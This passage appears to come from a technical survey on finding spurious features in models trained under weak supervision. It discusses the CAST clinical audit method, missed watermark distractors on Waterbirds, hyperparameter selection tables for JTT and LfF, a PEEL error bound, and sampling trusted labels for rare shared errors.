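Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, applied automated inspection to the task of predicting which patients would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. Their method, CAST, looks for features that respond to the form of a medical note, such as templates and separators. A language model was given the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly. CAST suppressed a feature during training only if the model classified it as an irrelevant artifact in three separate runs.

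CAST ranked patients by risk more accurately than ordinary training in five of the eight main configurations and less accurately in the other three. In the best case, it raised AUROC from 0.832 to 0.858, but deleting the artifacts from the notes gave 0.855. All the notes came from one institution, so the tests couldn't show whether CAST helps at a hospital with different templates.

Requiring three matching verdicts reduces the judge's random errors but not its consistent ones. Mu and Chen had no clinicians' labels to check the verdicts against, and they warn that some of the suppressed features could carry valid clinical information. A similar concern applies to strong students, because some of their features may be too subtle for a weaker inspector to recognise.

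### Checking whether the search is complete

A search can run out of candidates before it has found every distractor. With generated edits on the watermarked Waterbirds images, MD-PEEL identified the background in all three runs but never the watermark. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed within about a point of its original level, too small a change to reveal the miss. Alavi noticed it only because the test set included labelled images where the watermark was misleading.

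Trusted labels also matter for choosing a method's settings. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose theirs by worst-group accuracy on validation data with true labels and known groups. When they used average accuracy instead, the results were much worse:

| Method and dataset | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| JTT, CelebA | 81.1% | 40.6% |
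| LfF, Waterbirds | 78.0% | 44.1% |
| LfF, CelebA | 77.2% | 24.4% |

The validation set could be small. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 validation images, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. But someone had to know the distractor to sort those images into groups, so even methods that train without a list of distractors used one to choose their settings.

PEEL comes with a guarantee that shows where trusted labels enter. Leaving out the allowances for sampling error, the model's error rate after any one of the tested edits is at most

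error on ordinary inputs + (share of accepted edits that change the answer) / (1 − share of accepted edits that are faulty)

The guarantee assumes that the validator doesn't favour some kinds of input over others. It also covers only the edits that PEEL tried, so an undiscovered distractor could still cause any number of errors. The first term must be computed with true labels. With weak labels, it would measure disagreement with the supervisor, which can be lower for a student that follows the distractor than for one that is always right.

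A few trusted labels on the inputs where the student and supervisor disagree would show which is right. But in the original two-feature example, those labels would not cover the 12% of inputs where both follow D and are wrong.

A random sample can include such shared errors, but it can easily miss rare ones. In UrbanCars, both distractors mislead in only 0.25% of the training images, so a random sample of 300 has a 47% chance of containing none. The engineer therefore needs to look for unusual inputs, for example from another hospital or another group of users, and get reliable labels for them. Even if the student gets all 50 inputs from a new source right, its error rate there could be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level, and it could be higher on sources nobody has sampled.
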